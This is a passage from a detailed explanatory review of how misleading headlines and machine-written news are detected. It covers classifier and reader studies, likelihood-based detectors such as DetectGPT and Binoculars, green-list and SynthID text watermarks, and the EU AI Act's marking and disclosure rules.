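Step-by-step reasoning made the small model label more previews as misleading but barely improved its accuracy. OMGuard matched the accuracy of a model about 30 times its size and found more of the misleading previews, though it also raised more false alarms. Real news would probably be harder, because Li and colleagues kept only the previews that two other language models labeled the same way, which removed many borderline cases.

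OMGuard can also correct a headline by adding up to three words. It could, for example, turn "Council raises parking fees" into "Council raises parking fees, makes Sundays free". It detected and corrected 75% of the misleading previews. The corrections depend on knowing what is missing. When Li and colleagues told a model that a headline was misleading but not why, the success rate was 17%.

Even much stronger models have trouble without the evidence. Yi gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, public claims with some context but not the fact-checkers' evidence. The models could often predict what readers would conclude from a claim, but were much worse at identifying how it misled readers, particularly when it left something out. This test wasn't specifically about headlines, but it makes sense that a model can't reliably notice that a fact is missing if it has never seen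 that fact.

### Asking a language model to judge

In an early test of general language models, the results depended heavily on human disagreement. Rony and colleagues gave three models the 60 headlines on which their annotators had often disagreed, along with the articles, and asked whether each headline was misleading. The last three columns show how many headlines each model called misleading.

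| Annotators who found the headline misleading | Headlines | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Two | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| One | 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 23 | 21 | 1 | 6 |

ChatGPT-3.5 labeled 55 of the 60 headlines misleading, so its answers did little to separate misleading headlines from accurate ones. ChatGPT-4 matched the annotators' labels in most of the clear cases, but flagged only 5 of the 19 disputed headlines as misleading.

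Rony and colleagues report 88% accuracy for ChatGPT-4, but this doesn't match their own counts. They classed a headline as misleading if at least one annotator thought it was, and by that rule ChatGPT-4 was right about 42 of the 60 headlines, or 70%. If at least two annotators had to think so, the same answers would score 80%. Leaving out the disputed headlines raises the score to 90%. These models are long out of date, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones.

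Political loyalties can add to the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers about headlines that their model had flagged on two partisan news sites. Liberal participants rated the liberal site's headlines less incongruent than the conservative site's, while the other participants rated the two sites about the same.

The headline a model is assessing can also sway its judgment. Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real and half invented. One headline was neutral, and the others used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive frame or the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was, both on five-point scales. The emotional wording led them to rate the same events as up to 0.88 points more severe.

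Changing a neutral verb to a negative one raised the models' misleadingness ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points. A model can therefore detect that a headline is slanted and still judge the event differently because of the slant. When Zhou and Zhang also gave the models the article, the severity bias fell by 54% to 80%, depending on the model.

The study's audit covered 63,926 real headlines, 20.7% of which used a number to shock readers, but the models did not rate these headlines. The experiment was much smaller, covered only Chinese news and tested each model at one point in time. The emotional headlines changed both the tone and the number, so the results don't show which had the effect. Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals that account for repeated ratings of the same event. Most importantly, they measured how far wording shifted the ratings, not how often the models correctly identified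 a misleading headline.

### Recognizing clickbait and naming its tactics

Clickbait detectors usually analyze only the headline, but they can catch some cases that an entailment check can't. "You'll never guess what the council did to parking" makes no claim to compare with the article, but its wording is typical of clickbait. These detectors can miss a false headline such as "Council slashes parking fees", which an entailment check could catch, because it looks like ordinary news.

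In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) wanted software to explain its clickbait warnings by naming the tactics used. They listed ten tactics, including withholding key information, exaggeration, direct appeals to the reader and vague references. They then had GPT-4o rewrite real news headlines with chosen tactics, so each clickbait headline came with a list of the tactics it was supposed to contain. One classifier decides whether a headline is clickbait, and another identifies its tactics.

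For the first task, Nofar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and compared it with larger models that were given instructions, either alone or with a few examples. BERT had an F1 score of 0.91. GPT-4o scored 0.40 with instructions alone and 0.43 with examples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.46 and 0.47 in its two tests. BERT had an advantage because its training data and the test both contained clickbait written by GPT-4o.

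The comparison may also be unfair because the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that clickbait made up about half of BERT's test headlines but only 11% to 16% of the larger models'. F1 tends to be lower when clickbait is rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of warnings.

Naming a headline's tactic also doesn't establish whether the headline is accurate. GPT-4o rewrote a headline about Meta's shares falling over its AI spending plans as "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" The dataset labels this as withholding information to provoke curiosity, but the original headline didn't say the stock fell overnight.

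*ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and Urban, 2026) presents a browser extension that can warn readers before or after they open an article. Its classifier reached an F1 of 91% on a combined set of public data. The extension also summarizes the article in one or two sentences, so readers can learn what the headline withheld. For the parking story, the summary could mention both the fee rise and the free Sundays. But a summary can introduce its own errors, as Apple's notifications showed, so it also needs to be checked against the article.

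## Can machine-written news be told from human writing?

Commercial detectors recognize most articles written entirely by a language model, and they rarely flag human ones. They miss far more when a model has only rewritten a person's text, and a headline gives them very little evidence. Most readers do little better than guessing when they try to tell machine-written news from human writing. Identifying whether a person or a model wrote an article does not establish whether the article is true.

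### How well do readers do?

In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers*, Maronikolakis, Schutze and Stevenson (2020) trained GPT-2 on headlines from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and asked 124 students and university staff to distinguish the model's headlines from real ones. Of the 3,435 answers, 50.4% were correct. Participants recognized 47.8% of the machine headlines and 55.9% of the real ones. The machine headlines that were easiest to spot often had grammatical errors or stopped too soon, like "Scientists Discover Gene That May Halt Ovarian". But more than 80% of participants mistook "Police Crack Down On Driving Offences" for a real headline.

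Longer texts are only slightly easier to judge. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites an experiment with stories, news articles and recipes, in which readers were right 58% of the time about GPT-2 and 50% about its successor, GPT-3. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, readers judged 57% of texts correctly. They did better on human texts (61%) than on machine ones (53%) because they tended to assume that a person had written what they read.

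In an experiment by Loth and colleagues that used news from six models, average authorship ratings for human and machine items did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart, because about 98% of the items were machine-written, which left few human ones for comparison. The published counts also conflict. If 1,054 participants had each judged at least five items, they would have made more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

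People who often use language models for writing seem to be much better at recognizing machine-written news. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took 150 articles from American publications such as the *New York Times* and had models write another 150 with the same titles and subtitles. Nine people judged the first 60 articles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing recognized 57% of the machine articles, but they also flagged about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. The five who often used them recognized 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. These five went on to judge all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

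The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed that human reporters repeatedly write "says", while models prefer variants such as "notes" and "explains". The others treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, although people make more.

Five people are too few to show how common it is to be able to spot machine-written articles, especially as the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled the first, who had done very well. The skill can also become outdated. One of the five recognized at least 87% of the articles by earlier models but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, because this reader relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author.

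### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so a similar model tends to assign higher probabilities to machine text than to human writing. The simplest likelihood detector therefore averages the log-probabilities of a text's words and flags the text if the average is high enough. But predictability also depends on the subject, and a routine weather report is predictable whoever writes it.

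DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, introduced, reduces this problem by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself:

1. A second model blanks out two-word stretches, about 15% of the article in all, and fills the gaps with other words. It does this about 100 times.
2. The model suspected of writing the article calculates the log-probability of the original, x, and of every altered version, x̃.
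3. The detector subtracts the average for the altered versions from the figure for the original.

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

If the model wrote the article, it chose words to which it assigned high probability, so most changes make the text less probable. Changes to a human-written article can raise or lower its probability. The detector therefore calculates d, the article's log-probability minus the average for its altered versions. In an invented example, a machine-written article has a log-probability of −600 and its altered versions average −630, so d = 30. For a human-written article, the figures might be −700 and −701, so d = 1. The detector divides d by how much the altered versions' log-probabilities vary, and flags the article if the result exceeds a threshold.

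DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. It works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, but editors often don't have these, and they were not available for ChatGPT, for example.

Binoculars needs neither the altered versions nor the original model. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, designed it to deal with what they call the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain unlikely combinations of words. A detector that doesn't know the request may take them for human originality. Binoculars therefore estimates how surprising a text on that subject would be if a machine had written it:

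B = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity

Binoculars scores a text with a ratio. The numerator, log-perplexity, measures how improbable the words are under one model. The denominator measures how much two closely related models' next-word predictions differ, on average, over the same text. An odd subject raises both numbers, so it has less effect on the ratio. GPT-4's paragraph about a capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, high enough to look human. Its score was 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Binoculars flags anything below about 0.90, so it correctly identified the paragraph as machine-written.

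Hans and colleagues report that the detector Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones. In an experiment by Russell and colleagues, Binoculars' more sensitive setting caught all 30 ordinary GPT-4o articles but only 22 of the 30 by the newer o1-Pro.

### Learning from labeled examples

A classifier learns from texts whose authorship is known, so its developers don't have to specify how machine text differs from human writing. It may use vocabulary, sentence structure or patterns that nobody has identified.

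Grover is the best-known early example of controlled text generation for news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) first trained it to write articles, using 120 gigabytes of real news. It could write an article to match a given headline, date and publisher, much as CTRL could write text to match a web address. Grover also rewrote articles from propaganda sites, using details such as the headline and publisher. Raters gave the originals an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3 and the rewrites 2.42.

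The researchers then trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 human ones. It classified 92% of test articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best of the other models. The researchers attribute part of this success to how models choose words. A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities occasionally picks an odd one, the next words build on it, and the text drifts away from normal writing. Considering only the most probable words avoids the drift but leaves a different pattern for a detector to learn.

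The 92% figure overstates how well detection would work in practice. The generator and the detector were the same network, saved at two points in its training, and the detector had been trained on thousands of the generator's articles. A newsroom would seldom know which model might have produced an article.

Pangram, a current commercial classifier, is supposed to recognize text from many models. Its maker says that repeatedly training it on human texts that are easy to mistake for machine writing keeps its false alarms close to zero.

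### Independent tests of detectors

Detector vendors advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on machine text and GPTZero's claim of 99.39% accuracy overall. Independent tests mostly support such figures for long texts that a model wrote in an ordinary way.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on several kinds of text, including 300 human news articles and matching articles by each of four models. In 2026 the research organization Epoch AI tested three of those detectors on 495 human and 594 machine passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, not news. In half the machine passages, a model tried to imitate a particular author.

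| Detector | Human news flagged, 2025 | Machine news missed, 2025 | Human passages flagged, 2026 | Ordinary machine passages missed, 2026 | Imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |
| RoBERTa, a free detector | 78% | 6–14% | – | – | – |

The ranges cover the four models. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the test texts, which made the 2025 results somewhat better than a user could expect. Epoch AI used the default settings.

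Larger samples confirm that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for machine writing. It flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) and 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). But when language models rewrote human abstracts in the second study, Pangram labeled between 26% and 45% of the rewrites fully human, depending on the field. Its results also varied widely with the version of the rewriting model.

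General language models now detect machine-written text about as well as specialized detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the specialized detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. GPT-4o, from 2024, had judged authorship with only 55% accuracy on a smaller sample.

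Desai and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates, so none could have seen them in training. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. Nobody knew for certain who had written them, so these figures don't measure accuracy. One of the study's authors works for Pangram.

### Why headlines are hard

A single word is weak evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so detectors have to combine evidence from many words. This is harder for a headline, which has only about a dozen.

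Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate how many words a detector needs. It gives each token a score, and the average score is slightly higher for machine text (μ₁) than for human text (μ₀). Individual scores vary widely around those averages, with a spread of σ₁ for machine text and σ₀ for human text. The minimum number of tokens is

n = (1/ρ) · ((z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

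The values z₀ and z₁ depend on how many false alarms and misses the user will accept. For 1% false alarms and 20% misses, they are 2.33 and 0.84. The factor ρ allows for neighbouring words that partly repeat the same evidence. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan, the spreads are 1, the averages differ by 0.25 and ρ is 0.54, so the detector needs 298 tokens. Halving the difference between the averages would quadruple the number of tokens needed.

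They also tested real detectors on passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, and on machine text from two small models. The table shows how much machine text each detector caught, with its threshold set separately for each text length so that it flagged about 5% of human passages.

| Length in tokens | Average log-probability | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% |
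| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

At headline length, the simpler method did no better than flagging 5% of all texts at random, which would catch 5% of the machine-written ones, and Binoculars was not much better. Using a threshold meant for longer texts can increase false alarms. The Binoculars threshold for 200 tokens wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human passages, because the averages of short texts vary more. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector report "not enough text" when it would catch too little machine text at a given length. If it had to catch at least half, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would give a result.

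Commercial detectors may do better, but there is little evidence on short news. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words, apparently including only nine news passages per model. Pangram missed up to two of the nine and GPTZero up to four, depending on the model. Originality.ai did not score some passages because of their length. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector became less accurate as the researchers shortened essays from about 300 words to 50. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the machine texts its classifiers missed were most often 14 words long.

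Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly identified 85.7% of their headlines as human-written or machine-written, even though the headlines averaged only seven words. This seems to contradict the points above, but the classifier had learned from about 130,000 headlines, the machine-written ones all came from GPT-2, and some of those broke off mid-phrase. A detector for today's news would have to recognize the output of many better models, most of which it had not been trained on. Some headlines also contain no evidence of their origin, since a person and a program could both write "Council raises parking fees".

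### What does a flag mean if most news is human?

As with incongruent headlines, false alarms become a problem when machine-written articles are rare. If 500 of 10,000 articles (5%) are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of them flags 450. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human-written articles, that adds 95 false alarms. About one in six flagged articles (95 of 545) would then be human-written, so a flag alone does not prove that a machine wrote the article.

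The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The last row below applies the Binoculars figures at 10 tokens to 10,000 headlines with the same share of machine writing.

| Detector | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 450 | about 10 | 2% |
| Binoculars on headlines | 53 | 475 | 90% |

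The detector in the first row would still give a fairly good estimate of how common machine writing is. It flags 5.45% of the articles when the true figure is 5%, because the 50 machine articles it misses partly offset the 95 human ones it flags. A detector can therefore be useful for measuring AI use across many newspapers without being reliable enough to justify accusing one reporter.

### How much do American newspapers use AI?

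Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles machine-written and 3.9% a mixture of human and machine writing, or 9.1% in total.

AI use varied widely. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mainly Spanish. Across the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles. Most of the people who wrote the flagged opinion pieces were guest writers, and regular columnists had almost no pieces flagged.

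The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers, and two others banned the use of AI.

False alarms can't explain much of the 9.1%. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when few writers could have used a chatbot. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be mistakes. But this check covers only opinion pieces in three national newspapers, and the rate may be different for local news. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of a sample of articles Pangram had labeled human, but on only 78% of those it had labeled machine-written. Russell and colleagues think most of the gap arises because the two detectors treat mixed articles differently.

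The true figure could also be higher than 9.1%, since Pangram misses some machine text, especially text that a model has only rewritten. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a later version of Pangram caught only 71% of machine texts in languages other than English. Pangram employees helped write the newspaper study, so it would be worth repeating with another detector. The researchers planned to keep updating their results online. Their published figures describe the summer of 2025, and newspapers' habits may have changed since.

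### When a person and a model share the work

Pangram labeled about 43% of the articles flagged in the newspaper study "mixed", meaning that it classified some passages as human and others as machine-written. The label doesn't show how the articles were produced. A reporter may have written the story and asked a model to improve two paragraphs, or a model may have written it from a press release before an editor replaced the opening. Russell and colleagues also found an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that Pangram labeled human, although it contained a quotation that looked machine-written. The person quoted had probably used AI to write the statement, so the reporter may not have known.

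Researchers don't agree on how much editing makes a text machine-written. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a language model as machine-written, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram requires more extensive changes. A lightly edited article can therefore count as human in one study and machine-written in another, even if neither detector made a mistake.

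Desai and colleagues ask separately who supplied a text's ideas and who wrote its sentences. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the text, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas in 99% of cases and the source of the wording in 81%. The distinction is useful for rewritten news such as the DCWeekly articles, which took their facts from other outlets and their wording from a model.

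People find mixed texts difficult too. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters correctly classified 23% of human texts that AI had lightly edited and 30% of those it had heavily edited. They also called 12 of 30 purely human texts mixed. Detectors can make the same mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined essays written before ChatGPT, so any finding of its use was a false alarm. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled these essays machine-written, but their false-alarm rates rose when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use. For GPTZero, counting low-confidence verdicts as well made the rate about ten times as high.

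### Defences against paraphrasing

Paraphrasing machine-written text generally makes it harder to detect. One defence is to train detectors on paraphrased text. In the experiment with frequent users of language models, a version of Pangram designed for disguised text detected 29 of the 30 most heavily disguised articles, compared with 27 for the standard version. It also wrongly flagged three of the 30 human articles, one more than the standard version. It may therefore catch more disguised text but raise more false alarms, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

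Experienced readers are another defence. The five frequent users, by majority vote, identified all 30 disguised articles and flagged none of the human-written ones. Checking every article this way would be slow and expensive, but a newspaper could do it before accusing a writer.

Hans and colleagues mention a third approach, in which the company running a model keeps a record of all the text the model generates. An editor could then ask whether a suspicious article resembles anything in the record. Like a watermark, this requires the company's cooperation, and it doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers.

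## Can generated text be marked or labelled at the source?

A company that runs a model can mark the text it generates by changing how its software picks words. This adds a pattern called a watermark, whereas the detectors described so far rely on patterns that arise by accident. Anyone with the right key can later find the watermark in a full-length article, but a headline is usually too short. Since August 2026, European Union law has required AI companies to mark generated text and some publishers to tell readers when they publish it.

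### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a watermark that is simple enough to check by hand. Before the model writes each token, the software takes these steps:

1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a share g of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, and calls those tokens green. The same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same green list, but the list changes from one position to the next.
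3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4 compared with the rest.
4. It picks the next token using the altered probabilities.

Watermarking is much like guided decoding, except that the favoured ("green") words have nothing in common. Suppose that after "Council raises parking", a model gives "fees" and "charges" a 50% chance each. If only "charges" is green, its probability rises to 88%, and the headline is no worse for the reader.

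The bonus has less effect when one word is clearly the best. If "raises" has a probability of 99% and isn't green, while "slashes" has a probability of 1% and is green, the bonus increases the probability of "slashes" to about 7%. In unlucky cases like this, this kind of watermark can make a false word more likely.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts how many of the text's tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list by chance about a share g of the time. For a text of T tokens, the detector calculates

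z = (green count − gT) / √(T · g · (1 − g))

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the bottom line is how much that number normally varies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts. The table shows the result when g is 0.25 and half the tokens in the marked text are green.

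| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens in marked text | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 15 | 3.75 | 7.5 on average | 2.2 |
| Short news item | 48 | 12 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Article | 800 | 200 | 400 | 16.3 |

A text has to be four times as long for z to double. For z to reach 4, the headline would need at least 11 green tokens out of 15. A newsroom could lower the threshold so that 8 were enough, but about 1.7% of human headlines would have that many by chance.

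A stronger watermark can be detected in shorter texts. One of the paper's examples has 36 tokens, 28 of them green, where chance would give 9. The probability of that happening by accident is about 6 in 100 trillion. But a larger bonus pushes the model towards less natural words.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method by having a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue news-like texts for about 200 tokens. With g at 0.25 and a bonus of 2, the detector caught 99.4% of about 500 marked passages and flagged no human-written ones. With a bonus of 1, it caught only 72.9%.

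The watermark detector mostly missed predictable passages. An ice hockey report that followed a fixed template had a z-score of only 2.4. In another passage, the model reproduced a memorized news article almost word for word, which left no choice of words to carry a watermark, and the z-score was −1.1. News has many such passages because a reporter can't replace a name, a score or a quotation with a synonym.

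### How SynthID-Text differs

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, avoids favouring particular words overall. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness used to pick a word (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

The software uses the key and the last four tokens to give every word in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1. It then draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times, and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each pair, the word with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random. Each round uses new scores, and the winner of the last round becomes the next word.

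With a single round and two equally likely words, "fees" and "charges", there are four equally likely ways to assign the scores:

| Score of "fees" | Score of "charges" | Probability of "charges" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the first row, "charges" loses only if both draws are "fees", which happens a quarter of the time. Averaged over the four rows, its probability is 50%, the same as without the watermark. The average also stays the same when the words are not equally likely. A false word with a probability of 1% may become more or less likely at a particular position, but across many positions it still appears 1% of the time.

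To check a text, the detector averages the scores of its words:

score = (sum of the scores of all T words in all m rounds) / (m · T)

Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In the one-round example, marked text would average 0.625 where the model is choosing between two equally likely words, but only about 0.505 where one word has a probability of 99%. SynthID-Text therefore has the same difficulty with predictable text as the green-list method. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per word, though each extra round adds less than the one before.

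They tested the watermark on Google's Gemini chatbot by sending some users' requests to a version with the watermark and an equal number to one without. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which chance could explain. Votes are a rough measure, since a user may like a wrong answer. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in correctness, grammar, relevance, helpfulness or overall quality.

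The watermark slowed one model by 0.57%. It also made different answers to the same request somewhat more alike. In the researchers' tests, it was easier to detect than the best earlier methods, including the green-list method when both reduced text quality by the same amount.

### What a watermark can miss

Editing weakens a watermark because every replaced word removes some of the evidence, but long texts can survive a good deal of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a strict version of their method that allows only green words, with half the vocabulary green. If someone changed 200 words of a 1,000-word text in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. However, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that replacing every word removes the mark. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026)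 reports that detection is much less reliable after automated paraphrasing or translation, and in texts of fewer than 60 tokens.

People who run a model on their own computers control how it picks words, so they can leave out the watermark. McCutcheon and Brogly asked small models of this kind for fake headlines. A propagandist with a capable open model has no reason to mark its output, but a newspaper that uses a commercial chatbot will often publish marked text without knowing it.

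Detecting a watermark also doesn't prove that AI wrote the original text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude, Anthropic's model, had tidied or translated it. The risk is much greater for translation, because Claude chooses every word and the whole text therefore carries the watermark, even if a reporter reported and wrote the original. If Claude only corrects the grammar, nearly all the words are still the reporter's, and the few corrections may not carry enough of the watermark to detect. Anthropic states that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

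A negative result means even less, because each company has its own watermarking key. Checking an article for Claude's watermark would not reveal that Gemini had written it.

### Which companies mark their text?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced or announced text watermarks by late 2026. Google adopted SynthID-Text for Gemini after the live test, and Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists watermarks for all its recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and for several older ones. The watermarks apply worldwide because Anthropic has no reliable way to limit them to one region. For some older models, the watermark may be missing if a developer has changed the settings that control how the model picks words.

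OpenAI has been more cautious. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that its watermarking system, textGrain, covers eligible users in the EU and that business customers elsewhere can switch it on. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's tests showed editing could weaken the mark. According to a mathematical analysis, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the system's design itself makes detection harder. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

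Most readers can't check for these marks themselves. Anthropic's detector is open to approved organizations such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, so an editor at an approved newspaper could test a suspicious article. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first.

### What does EU law require?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-altered if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest, which would probably include a council's parking fees.

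The news media have a large exception. The European Commission explains that deployers don't have to disclose the use of AI if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Bristows notes that the review has to come before publication. A newspaper with a working editorial process can therefore print machine-written articles without a label. Similar rules might not change much at American newspapers, which rarely disclose their use of AI.

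The exception makes someone answerable for the text but doesn't guarantee that it is right. An editor who reads and approves "Council raises parking fees" has met the condition, even though the headline leaves out the free Sundays.

The EU postponed part of Article 50 shortly before it took effect. The amending law appeared on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It gave systems on the market before 2 August four more months to comply with the marking rule (Lewis Silkin, 2026), but did not delay the other duties in Article 50 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

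| Duty | Who has it | Start date | In force on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark output of systems launched from 2 August 2026 | Providers | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Mark output of systems launched earlier | Providers | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Disclose AI text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Make watermark detectors work together, under the code of practice | Providers that signed the code | 2 February 2027 | No |

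Both legal duties therefore apply in full on 6 December 2026, four days after the extension for older systems ended. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that publishers don't have to label text they published before the rules applied.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers should mark generated text. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to show that their own methods are adequate. Under the code, providers should put two layers of marking on most content, one of them signed metadata attached to the file. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for it.

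Providers that sign the code have to watermark text of more than 200 tokens but not "very short text", which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets as anything under 200. A headline on its own is far shorter than that. The exemption seems reasonable given how few green words a headline can contain, but it means the code doesn't require providers to mark the texts most people read.

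The limit applies to hidden watermarks, not to visible labels. A publisher that runs AI-generated headlines on public affairs without human review may still have to disclose that AI wrote them. According to Freshfields, the code requires that readers be able to recognize a label immediately, without clicking or tapping. A notice behind a "See more" button, like the one for Google's headlines in Discover, would not meet that standard.

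The code also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, because a wrong result could mislead the public. It allows companies to keep records of generated text, the approach Hans and colleagues mentioned, but not as a substitute for a watermark.

About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission's list (2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. The deployers include some news sites, such as Delfi and 15min in Lithuania. Signing commits a company to follow the code but doesn't establish that it already marks its text.

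### How do readers react to an AI label?

Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowers its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether it is true or false and whether a person or a machine wrote it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found this in two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. The Decoder, covering the study, notes that readers were as sceptical of human headlines falsely labelled as AI-generated as they were of real AI headlines.

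Participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave people different definitions of the term to explore the reasons for their distrust. They concluded that readers assume AI has written everything without human supervision. The label could therefore be unfair to a reporter who used a model only to tidy a few sentences. The EU code partly addresses this with separate icons for fully generated content and content that AI has modified.

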